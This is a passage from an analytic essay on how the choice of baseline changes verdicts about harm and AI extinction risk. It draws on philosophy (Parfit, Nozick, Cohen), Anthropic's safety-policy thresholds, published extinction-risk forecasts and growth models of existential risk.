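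A *with-and-without* baseline, which philosophers call counterfactual, is the course events would have taken without the act. American officials use one to assess environmental damage. *Baseline* (2003), a presentation from one of their meetings, defines it as the condition a natural resource would be in today without the spill, which may differ from its condition before the spill.

A *fixed-date* baseline is the state of the world on a chosen date. Later actions don't change it, so it reveals slow losses that people would miss if they compared each year only with the last. Under the Kyoto Protocol, for example, most rich countries measured their cuts in greenhouse gases against their 1990 emissions.

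A *moralised* baseline is what would happen if everyone did as they should. In the example, it leaves out the illegal fishing but keeps the dredging, which was licensed. Someone who thought the dredging was also wrong would put the baseline at 1,000 tonnes.

American regulators normally use the with-and-without kind. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions on regulatory analysis, defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action, which makes it a forecast. If a river is getting dirtier, an agency should compare the river under a clean-up rule with the dirtier river expected without the rule, rather than with the river as it is now. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice would change the results, the agency should consider using more than one.

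That definition dates from 2003. The budget office replaced the circular in November 2023, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 text with a draft of the new one and found many of the same ideas about baselines in both. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). The office did so the following month.

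Even with this definition, an agency has to decide whether earlier rules belong in the baseline. Suppose factories would emit 130 tonnes of a pollutant a year without controls, but already face a cap of 100. A new cap of 80 cuts emissions by 20 tonnes compared with the existing cap and by 50 compared with no controls. Both figures are correct, but an agency that wants its new rule to look effective has a reason to quote the larger one.

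### When someone else would have caused the harm

With-and-without comparisons give strange results when someone else was about to cause the same harm. For example, an assassin might shoot a man one minute before a second assassin would have. If an act harms people only by leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the first assassin has deprived his victim of only one minute of life. Philosophers call such cases *pre-emption*, and most take them as a sign that this definition of harm is flawed.

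Under a before-and-after definition of harm, the assassin clearly harmed the man, who was alive and is now dead. But the definition fails when a harm prevents an improvement. A thief who steals a sick woman's medicine leaves her as sick as before, even though she would have recovered with it.

Other philosophers say that to harm people is to cause them to be in a bad condition, whatever would have happened otherwise. In an example from Joel Feinberg, a careless taxi driver crashes on the way to the airport and breaks his passenger's leg. The passenger misses his flight, which crashes and kills everyone on board. The driver accidentally saved the passenger's life, but he still broke the passenger's leg, and on this view that counts as harm. The added-risk test also ignores what would have happened otherwise.

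In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit kept the with-and-without comparison but applied it to the conduct of a group. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither has made him worse off. Parfit concluded that they harm him together, because he would have lived if both had held their fire. An act can therefore be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. He limited the group to the smallest number of people who could have spared the victim by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders.

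### Threats, offers and unowned land

In a 1969 essay on coercion, Nozick held, roughly, that a proposal is a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than in the normal or expected course of events, and an offer if it would make them better off. But the "expected" course, which serves as the baseline, can be the one people predict or the one morality requires. In his example, an owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with the usual beating, but a threat compared with a world in which nobody beats the slave. Nozick called it a threat, because when the two courses differ he used the one the recipient would prefer.

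An AI company that claims to make a dangerous race slightly safer is in a position partly like that of the slave owner in Nozick's example. Its work is a benefit compared with the same race without it, but may be a harm compared with a world in which nobody raced. However, the slave owner could simply stop, whereas one company cannot end the race, so the example fits the whole industry better than any single firm.

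Nozick faced the choice of baseline again when he wrote about property. John Locke had argued that people may take unowned land if they leave enough, and as good, for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick turned this proviso into a rule that the taking must leave nobody worse off than if the land had stayed open to everyone. He admitted that choosing the baseline needed more investigation than he could give it there.

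G. A. Cohen objected that this test is too easy to pass. Suppose Ann and Bob can each gather 10 sacks of grain from open land. If Ann takes the land and hires Bob, she gets 25 sacks and he gets 11. Bob is better off than when the land was open, so Nozick's rule allows it. But the rule leaves out that Bob might have had 18 sacks if they had owned the land jointly, or 25 if he had taken it first. A defender of the AI industry who shows that people are safer than they would be without AI makes a similar omission if a slower or more widely shared programme would have made them safer still.

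### Two clauses in Anthropic's policy

AI companies also have to choose baselines when they write safety rules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, includes a threshold for models that could help create new chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

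This is a fixed-date baseline, and it shows increases in risk that can be missed when each model is compared only with the one before. Suppose such a team had a 1% chance of success with the models of 2023, and each year's new model adds one percentage point. By 2033 the chance is 11%. A company that looked only at the latest one-point increase might never see a reason to act, even though the newest model adds 10 points compared with 2023. The baseline also keeps a company from saying that its model is below the threshold merely because a rival already sells one that is just as helpful.

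Anthropic chose a different baseline for its threshold on AI research carried out by AI systems. One way to cross the threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which the company defines as roughly twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research. In July 2026 it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if that progress were still far faster than it would be without advanced AI tools.

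Suppose AI capabilities have risen by 10 points a year on some index for several years. Human researchers working without AI tools would now manage only 3 points a year, because the easier discoveries have already been made, and the tools supply the other 7. Progress is more than three times as fast as it would be without the tools, but no faster than in earlier years, so it does not cross the threshold if the baseline is the past rate.

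The company compares progress with the past because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may well stay steady. The comparison makes sense for that purpose, but it would be a poor way to judge how much AI tools contribute to any danger from fast progress. It may also give little warning, because the trend stays steady only while the human contribution falls about as fast as the AI contribution grows. If the human contribution stopped falling, the pace would start to rise. The policy has a partial safeguard, since a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, regardless of the overall pace of progress.

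### One set of figures and several verdicts

The effect of the baseline is easiest to see with numbers. Consider an imaginary AI developer, firm F, and suppose that the risk of human extinction this century is

- 2% if nobody develops advanced AI
- 4% if governments arrange a coordinated slowdown
- 8% if all developers continue
- 8.5% if F alone stops.

All four figures are invented. The last is the highest because, in this example, F is more careful than its rivals, who would take over its customers and lose the benefit of its safety research. F's own systems account for 2 of the 8 points.

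For simplicity, suppose that dangers unrelated to AI account for 2 percentage points of the risk in every case. The industry's systems then add 6 points if everyone continues and 2 points under a slowdown. If AI also removed some of the other dangers, the industry's added risk would have to be more than 6 points to give the same total of 8%.

The table shows the results of the added-risk test with a limit of one point, and of the net-change test with each of the four outcomes as the baseline.

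| Test and baseline | F continues | The whole industry continues | Coordinated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk, limit of 1 point | 2 points: fails | 6 points: fails | 2 points: fails |
| Net change from no advanced AI (2%) | +6: fails | +6: fails | +2: fails |
| Net change from a slowdown (4%) | +4: fails | +4: fails | 0: same outcome |
| Net change from all continuing (8%) | 0: same outcome | 0: same outcome | −4: passes |
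| Net change from F alone stopping (8.5%) | −0.5: passes | −0.5: passes | −4.5: passes |

F passes only in the last row, which is close to the comparison in companies' marginal-risk rules. The slowdown halves the risk compared with the present course, but it fails both the added-risk test and the comparison with a world without AI. Someone who rejected it for those reasons and got the present course instead would face twice the risk.

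In the net-change rows, the columns for F and for the industry are identical because "F continues" and "the whole industry continues" describe the same future, with a total risk of 8%. The question is which row each should use. In a with-and-without comparison, the risk would be 8.5% without F's own act and 2% without the industry's joint conduct.

Suppose now that F has exactly two rivals and that all three firms are alike, so each accounts for 2 of the industry's 6 points, and the risk would rise to 8.5% if any one of them stopped alone. Each firm can truthfully report that it lowers the total risk by half a point. Their reported reductions add up to 1.5 points, yet together the firms raise the risk by 6 points. The case has the same structure as Parfit's case of the two gunmen, but involves probabilities of harm. The smallest group that could bring the risk down to 2% by stopping is all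 three firms, so on Parfit's view they impose the danger together. But his view does not imply that F should stop alone, since that would raise the risk.

### What could make one baseline correct

An obvious answer is that the baseline should be something the chooser can bring about. F cannot produce a world without advanced AI, so it makes little sense to tell F's directors that continuing is wrong because such a world would be safer. They need to know what would happen if F stopped, including how others would respond.

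The White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ, 1981) gave federal agencies similar advice on environmental reviews, in guidance it has since withdrawn. If doing nothing would lead others to act in predictable ways, an agency had to include the results in its review. For example, refusing permission for a railway might lead to a new road and more lorries. But the CEQ also told agencies to examine reasonable alternatives that they had no power to carry out, partly because the analysis might persuade Congress to change the law. By the same reasoning, F should include the coordinated slowdown in its analysis. F cannot order a slowdown, but it can support one and show governments that it would halve the risk.

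F also has options between continuing and stopping, such as releasing fewer models while keeping up its safety research, or promising to stop if its rivals do. If one of these would bring the total down to 7%, continuing as before would fail the stronger form of the net-change test, even though 8% is lower than 8.5%.

The right baseline also depends on who is choosing. A government can stop every firm in its territory but not foreign ones. Suppose F and one rival are based in the same country, and halting both would lower the risk to 7%. Allowing both to continue then raises the risk by one point, even though F, considered alone, lowers it by half a point. Humanity as a whole, or governments able to act together, could choose either the slowdown or the world without advanced AI, so for them the present course looks much worse.

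Anthropic's policy shows how easy it is to combine one decision-maker's measure of risk with another's options. Anthropic uses society's measure, the total risk from all developers, but considers only one developer pausing while the others continue. That option belongs to a single firm, whereas society could make every developer pause. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic does keep the two apart. It lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

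A third possibility is that fairness settles the baseline. If F's rivals are acting wrongly by racing, perhaps F should not be able to use their wrongdoing to make its own conduct look good. Similarly, a firm that planned to release a model with no safeguards, and then released it with weak ones, deserves little credit for the improvement. In the example, this moralised baseline would be 4% if everyone ought to slow down and 2% if nobody ought to build advanced AI.

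People disagree about what everyone ought to do. Someone who thinks developers have a duty to cure diseases quickly might put the moralised baseline at 8%, and the comparison would then repeat the original dispute. Using such a baseline to guide action can also be dangerous. If F stopped because everyone should, and nobody else did, the risk would rise to 8.5%. Fairness is therefore more useful for deciding who deserves blame, or who should pay for safety measures, than for deciding what F should do next. An attributional baseline, which assigns each firm the risk from its own systems, also suits questions of responsibility.

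People arguing about AI often have different choosers in mind. A campaigner says the industry is making extinction four times as likely, from 2% to 8%. F's chief executive says her company makes the world safer, because the risk is 8% rather than 8.5%. A diplomat says a treaty would halve the danger, from 8% to 4%. All three are right on the figures above, but the campaigner has not shown that F should close, and the chief executive has not shown that governments should leave the industry alone.

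The same confusion can arise with the arguments in earlier sections. Bostrom's calculations about when to launch superintelligence treat humanity as a single patient choosing when to have an operation, so a company that cites them to defend its own launch is treating a choice that belongs to everyone as its own. Russell aimed his complaint about Russian roulette at governments, which can stop many companies at once, so showing that one company's withdrawal would make little difference does not answer him.

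People who agree that F is the chooser can still disagree about the figure of 8.5%. If F stopped, the 2 points of risk from its own systems would disappear. F could therefore say that continuing lowers the total risk only if stopping would raise its rivals' share by more than half, from 4 points to over 6.

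## Baseline one: a world without advanced AI

AI cannot remove more extinction risk than there would be without it. AI can therefore lower the total risk only if it adds less risk than there would be in a world without advanced AI. If everything other than AI carries a 1% risk of extinction this century, even a system that removed all of that risk would lower the total only if its own risk were below 1%.

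The cap is tighter if AI removes only some of the other risk. Let *B* be the risk without AI, *f* the fraction of it that AI would remove, and *a* the risk that AI adds. If the risks are independent, AI lowers the total only when

*a* < *fB* / (1 − (1 − *f*)*B*),

which for small *B* is close to *f* × *B*. If AI removed half of a 1% risk, it could add no more than about 0.5%. The company in the opening example could add 2% and still pass because its analysts put the other dangers at 6%. Had they put them at 1%, it would have failed even if its model removed every one of them.

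The cap applies only to extinction. People who also count longer lives or economic growth may accept a larger risk, as Bostrom and Jones do in their models.

### What the survival record says about natural risks

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can measure its rate directly, and a list of known hazards might leave some out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, instead estimated the risk from how long humans have survived. Humans would be very unlikely to have survived this long under a high constant hazard, so their survival sets an upper limit on the hazard.

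| Record | Chance of surviving that long at the limit | Yearly limit | Limit over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

The top row is nearly certain and the other two are only likely. All three are upper limits, so the true risk may be much lower.

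The record might be long only because of survivorship bias, since a species has to last long enough to invent science before it can do this calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how a species gets that far. In the simplest, science arrives by chance at a constant rate, and correcting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however low that rate is. If extinction were very likely, the few species that reached science would have done so unusually early, so their records would be short. For example, if species typically died out after 1,000 years and science took a million years on average, the few that reached it would do so after about 1,000 years, whereas humans have already existed for 200 times that long.

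The argument fails if science always takes nearly the same time to develop, almost 200,000 years, because every species able to ask the question would then have a long record. The paper calls this implausible because chance plays some part in virtually all biological and cultural change.

Neither these limits nor the argument in the *Stern Review* covers newer dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens, which make up most of the risk in other estimates.

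### Estimates that include human-made dangers

Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are for existential catastrophe over the next century, not extinction alone. He put all natural risks combined at 1 in 10,000, in line with the bottom row of the table. He gave nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics 1 in 30 and AI 1 in 10. His total was 1 in 6, which leaves about 7% for everything except AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he meant these numbers to show the right order of magnitude and warned readers not to treat them as precise.

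In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new numbers because none of the risks had moved far. Climate risk fell partly because people had cut emissions and partly because scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming, which made the estimate more accurate without making anyone safer.

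*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Ord's figures to identify which dangers could justify speeding up AI development. Natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together pose an existential risk of only about 0.3% over a century. The case for speed must therefore depend on engineered pandemics and on technologies that do not exist yet, such as advanced nanotechnology.

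Ord's estimates are one person's judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered estimates from a wider group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For AI alone, the figures were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute.

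*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's newest survey, from May and June 2026, which asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. "Rapid" means that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

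The table compares AI's share of each total with the risk from other sources. The last column gives the fraction of that other risk that AI would have to remove to offset its own.

| Forecast | AI | Everything else | Fraction AI must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 7% | more than all |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.62% | about 60% |
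| Experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 3% | all |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 6.9% | about 30% |
| Experts, catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% | more than all |
| Experts in 2026, catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid | 10% | 5% | more than all |

AI could lower the total risk only on the superforecasters' figures. On everyone else's, the lowest possible total with AI would sometimes equal the total in a world without it, but would usually exceed it.

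The subtraction is rough, because the median forecast for the total may not equal the sum of the medians for each cause. The superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.074% from nuclear war, about 0.012% from pathogens and 0.0043% from natural hazards other than disease. These add up to 0.09%, and the other half a percentage point of non-AI risk left by the subtraction has no named cause. If 0.09% is the better figure for non-AI risk, even the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is about four times the cap.

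The 0.38% also averages over futures in which nobody builds advanced AI this century. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. Hadshar lists this as AI risk, although the question didn't specify a cause. If AI accounts for the whole 1%, AI risk exceeds the 0.62% left for other causes, and AI fails the test on the superforecasters' figures too.

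These forecasters also did not estimate *B* itself, because they were describing a world that is developing AI. In that world, the risk of a pandemic might be lower because AI speeds up vaccine design, or higher because it helps people make pathogens. In the 2026 survey, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% if AI progress is slow, and attributes roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. Those figures imply about a 5% chance of catastrophe from other causes, the same as under rapid progress. So the experts do not seem to expect faster AI to make the rest of the world much safer, though an estimate pieced together from medians is weak evidence.

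We have little reason to trust any of these numbers very far. Forecasters in the tournament submitted their last answers a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody knows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to questions about 2100. Participants had four months to persuade one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much.

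### Longer periods and wider definitions

The cap is higher for periods that extend beyond this century, because the background risk keeps accumulating. For each period, the table shows the largest launch risk at which launching could still lower the total risk, assuming a successful launch ended all other danger for good.

| Period | Background risk of 0.01% a century | 1% a century | 7% a century |
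|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.01% | 1% | 7% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 9.6% | 52% |
| 10,000 years | 1% | 63% | 99.9% |

With a background risk of 1% a century, someone who cares about the next thousand years could accept a launch risk of almost 10%. This assumes that people would find no other way to reduce the background risk in that time. More importantly, it compares launching with never launching, so it can support building superintelligence eventually but gives little reason to hurry. If people waited 50 years, they would run a background risk of only about 0.5%, and would gain if the delay cut the launch risk from 10% to 9%.

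Replacing extinction with existential risk also raises the cap, at least on the published figures. Ord's 7% for non-AI existential risk is about eleven times the superforecasters' 0.62% for non-AI extinction. The largest gap is for engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at 3.3% and the superforecasters at 0.01%. Part of that gap is disagreement, but part is the broader definition, since a pandemic could permanently ruin civilisation without killing everyone.

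Anyone who raises *B* by counting dystopias also has to count the ones that AI might cause, so the risk from AI grows too, and may grow faster. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), estimated AI risk from the record of comparable events, such as the arrival of humans among other large animals. His averages for the chance of extinction by 2070 ran from 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combined the cases. His averages for the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control ran from 16% to 26%. He expects existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of human control, to fall somewhere between the extinction and resource figures.

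### The case that the background risk is high

People who want AI for protection mostly worry about future inventions. Only a few governments can build nuclear weapons, but *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that synthetic biology could eventually let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe. Preventing that might take universal surveillance or far better cooperation between countries than exists now. Bostrom's argument about the order in which technologies arrive is also based on the danger of future inventions.

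Scott Aaronson argued on balance for continuing AI development with extreme caution in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), which he wrote while working on safety at OpenAI. Some readers had mistaken his Faust parameter, the risk he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, for his estimate of the danger from AI, so he gave that estimate separately. He put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at about the same or perhaps higher. He put the risk of existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even before counting AI, citing nuclear war, runaway climate change and the collapse of ecosystems.

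Aaronson's high background risk supports this conclusion less than it seems to. If the risk without AI is 10%, and AI causes extinction in 2% of futures and prevents it in another 2%, the total is still 10%. If the background risk were 50%, the total would likewise stay at 50%. A high background risk gives AI more chances to help, but Aaronson's conclusion requires AI to be more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it, and he says only that it may be. He also compares existential catastrophe on one side with extinction on the other. And he thinks the rise of AI has certainly not reduced the older dangers so far, and may have made the world more volatile.

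### The case that other causes are unlikely to kill everyone

Killing most people is much easier than killing all of them. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat or fail to respond in time. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, but less than a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. Ord said there was no known scientific pathway by which a war with current arsenals would end the species, though he expected the arsenals to grow.

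Estimates for specific threats are similarly small. Freitas-Groff collected estimates for bioterrorism, asteroids, exploding stars and other proposed causes of extinction, and found an average risk of about 0.005% over fifty years, with a maximum of 0.056%. These figures are per threat, so the combined risk from several threats would be somewhat higher.

A reader of *On extinction risk over time and AI* called the risk of literal extinction from anything but AI "vanishingly small" for the foreseeable future. The exception this reader could imagine was biotechnology far beyond today's, which would probably take many decades to develop without AI. On that view, the world can safely pause AI for at least that long, provided researchers use the time to learn how to control it. This is a strong reply to people who want AI soon to protect against extinction, but a weaker one to people who fear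 a collapse lasting millennia, which the same reader thought moderately likely over several decades.

AI may bring on the dangers it is supposed to prevent, such as the new bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology listed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If those inventions would otherwise have taken centuries, a world without AI would face little risk from them this century, so protecting people against them should not count as a benefit of AI.

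People can also reduce the background risk without superintelligence. Ord describes two defences against pandemics: genetic sequencing to detect unknown pathogens in waste water, and ventilation or ultraviolet light to clean the air in shared buildings. Both work against natural and engineered diseases without helping an attacker. If such measures cut a 1% background risk to 0.5%, they would also halve the cap.

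### If AI would almost certainly kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, and Nate Soares is its president. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their view of superintelligence. Yudkowsky told a reporter he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, according to a 2025 New York Times article, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*.

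If the risk from superintelligence is 99.5%, the estimates of background risk hardly matter, because launching it would be far more dangerous than doing without it whether the other risks came to 0.1%, 7% or 50%. The only baseline with a comparable risk is a world in which somebody else launches it, and even then a company's own launch would make nobody safer. The dispute over background risk matters most to people whose estimates of AI risk are close to the estimates of background risk. Someone like Aaronson, who puts the risk from AI at 2%, could conclude that AI increases total risk if the background risk is 0.62%, but possibly reduces it if the background risk is 7%.

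In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that never creating smarter-than-human minds would be a great tragedy. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy, because people could take the time to do the job properly. Meanwhile, they say, medical research could continue with the help of narrowly focused AI. They are addressing people who hope that superintelligence will cure the dying, but the same point applies to extinction. If narrow AI can design vaccines, we should credit superintelligence only with the protection that narrow AI could not have provided.

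### Whether anyone can still choose this baseline

Nobody can now choose a world in which today's AI never existed, but governments acting together might still prevent superintelligence. Some have begun to restrict particular systems. In June 2026, the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, completed just before the suspension, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Blocking a release is a much smaller step than stopping development everywhere. Even a worldwide ban would last only as long as later governments kept it, so the most that governments can realistically choose is a delay of uncertain length.

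The baseline is still useful for checking claims about AI's benefits. A developer who says that extinction is less likely with AI than without it should be able to give a figure for the risk without it. If the developer puts that risk at 1% and the risk from AI at 2%, the claim is false. The comparison also measures how the whole industry affects everyone's safety, which matters to governments deciding how much to spend on a slowdown.

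The baseline is much less useful for judging a single company, because a world without advanced AI contains no rival developers. A careful company, like firm F, might make the risk lower than it would be if only careless rivals developed AI, and the cap leaves out that benefit.

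## Baseline two: the present course of AI development

Governments cannot go back to a world without advanced AI, so most policy debates start from where AI development is already heading. Using this baseline means comparing a departure from that course, such as a pause, a speed-up or a new law, with what would happen if companies, investors and governments carried on as people now expect.

Continuing always scores zero, because it is the same course of events as the baseline:

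net change from continuing = P(present course) − P(present course) = 0.

If the present course carried an 80% risk, continuing it would still score 0, but a new rule that raised the risk to 80.1% would fail the test.

### The burden of proof

A score of zero favors continuing the present course if nobody may change it without first proving that the change would lower the risk, but not if people compare every option and choose the one with the lowest total risk.

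Suppose analysts think a slowdown would change the risk by somewhere between −4 and +1 percentage points, with every value in that range equally likely. On average the slowdown would lower the risk by 1.5 points, but its supporters cannot prove that the risk would fall, so their proposal is rejected. Now suppose the slowdown is already in force and serves as the baseline. Returning to full speed would change the risk by between −1 and +4 points, and its supporters could not prove that the risk would fall either. The evidence is the same in both cases, so requiring proof from those who want a change favors whichever course is already under way.

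The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts part of this burden on people who want a slower pace. Its paper *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* examines the argument that AI companies are close to automating their own research and that governments should prepare to slow them down. IFP warns that a decision to slow AI progress "should not be taken lightly", because it could delay economic growth and new cures. It proposes thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research, with incentives for companies to move resources elsewhere once they cross one. Setting thresholds in advance would take some of the burden off critics, who would not have to argue the whole case again when a company reached one.

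A decision to speed up AI deserves the same care, but perhaps no one will ever explicitly make it, because hundreds of separate investments can raise the pace without any investor having to justify the total increase.

The present course of AI development leads to systems that nobody has yet used, so familiarity is a weak reason to ask more of people who want to change that course. In many other areas of life it is a good reason, because everyone has experience of the existing arrangement and knows roughly how it works.

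### Arguments about speed in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, briefly lists arguments on each side of the question of speed. Anthropic accepts that its work may help other developers move faster. They may copy its models' abilities by training on their outputs (distillation), which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent. They may also learn from leaks. Anthropic's commercial success may attract investment to the whole industry, while its demand for computing power leads suppliers to provide more.

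The paper's arguments that speed raises risk are all about lost time. Researchers would have less time to study systems that are advanced enough to be informative but not yet dangerous. Developers would have less time to improve their safeguards by trial and error, and the rest of the world would have less time to understand, adapt to and regulate AI.

On the other side, Anthropic says that speed could preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian regimes. It could also make it more likely that developers build highly advanced AI with methods like today's, which tend to avoid the kinds of training most likely to produce dangerous goals. Finally, highly advanced AI might arrive before computer hardware becomes more plentiful. More hardware could make progress at that stage even faster and concentrate power even more.

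Anthropic concludes that it "isn't obvious" whether faster development raises or lowers risk overall. But two of its reasons for thinking that speed lowers risk fit badly with its account of how it speeds up others. Democracies keep their lead only if they gain more from the acceleration than their rivals, but distillation and leaks can help developers anywhere. If Anthropic's demand leads suppliers to provide more computing power, it also makes hardware more plentiful, which is the source of danger in the hardware argument. The argument about training methods doesn't have this problem, but it depends on later methods being more dangerous, and a slower pace might give researchers time to find safer ones.

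Anthropic still judged that its development and deployment to date had passed a cost-benefit test for society. It treated acceleration as a caveat that it would continue to assess. If the company had needed to show that it was not raising total risk by speeding up the industry, it would have had to know the direction of that effect before reaching this judgment.

### Growing out of a dangerous period

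Economists have developed the case for speed in more detail. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model in which the yearly hazard of existential catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity passes through each level of technology once, so the total hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

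*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) is the yearly hazard at that level, and *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances. The chance of survival is e^(−*X*). If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at each level and *X* halves.

For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year until people develop technologies that end it, which will take 100 years at the present pace. The total risk is about 9.5%. At twice the pace, it is about 4.9%. If technology stopped advancing for good, the annual risk would never end and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Faster progress can lower the total risk even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous, because the danger ends sooner.

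The gain can be small. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is again 0.1% a year at first and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. If the leap came from an AI system that carried a risk of more than about 1.1%, the gain would disappear.

The argument also assumes that the world is on its way to becoming safe. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is inevitable however fast technology develops. Another assumption is that protective technologies speed up as much as dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which danger grows with technology, while protection improves only with time. Speeding up technology can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero, because danger grows faster than protection. Laws, treaties and public understanding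 may also improve only with time, and Anthropic fears the world would have less time to develop them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that growth can improve policy. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar idea about pollution. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. This conclusion depends on governments responding sensibly to the danger, so someone who expects them to regulate AI badly has a reason to reject it.

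### When the danger comes from building new systems

The result can also fail if AI poses mainly a transition risk, which comes from creating new systems rather than from having them. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard rise with the speed of progress, in proportion to *Ȧ*^*ζ*. The total hazard is then

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) × *Ȧ*^(*ζ*−1) d*A*.

The effect of speed depends on *ζ*.

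| *ζ* | What happens to the total hazard (*X*) if progress is twice as fast |
|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | Halves |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | Rises by 41% |
| 2 | Doubles |

When *ζ* is 1, each new system carries a fixed risk however quickly it follows the last, so ten systems carry the same total risk whether developers build them over one year or ten. Faster development increases the total risk if hurrying makes each system more dangerous, as it would if developers trained a new model before they understood the previous one. Nobody has measured *ζ* for AI.

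Good policy can raise the break-even value of *ζ* above 1, because faster progress gives governments a reason to spend more on safety. Once a society is giving up some consumption for safety, the break-even value is 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), where *γ* is risk aversion and *β* measures how strongly the hazard responds to safety policy. If both are 2, faster progress lowers the total hazard whenever *ζ* is below 3. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula overstates this effect, because it assumes that every safety measure covers many experiments at once, as monitoring waste water for new diseases does. Some measures, such as laboratory safety equipment, have to be provided separately for each laboratory.

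In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". If the safest growth rate is positive, stopping altogether is a mistake, but slowing down is still safer whenever progress is faster than that rate. The conclusion therefore does not support the reading in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary from a business newsletter, that slowing technological progress usually makes disaster more likely. The paper is also about technology as a whole, whereas a pause in frontier AI would leave people free to improve vaccines and disease detection.

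### The reversal test

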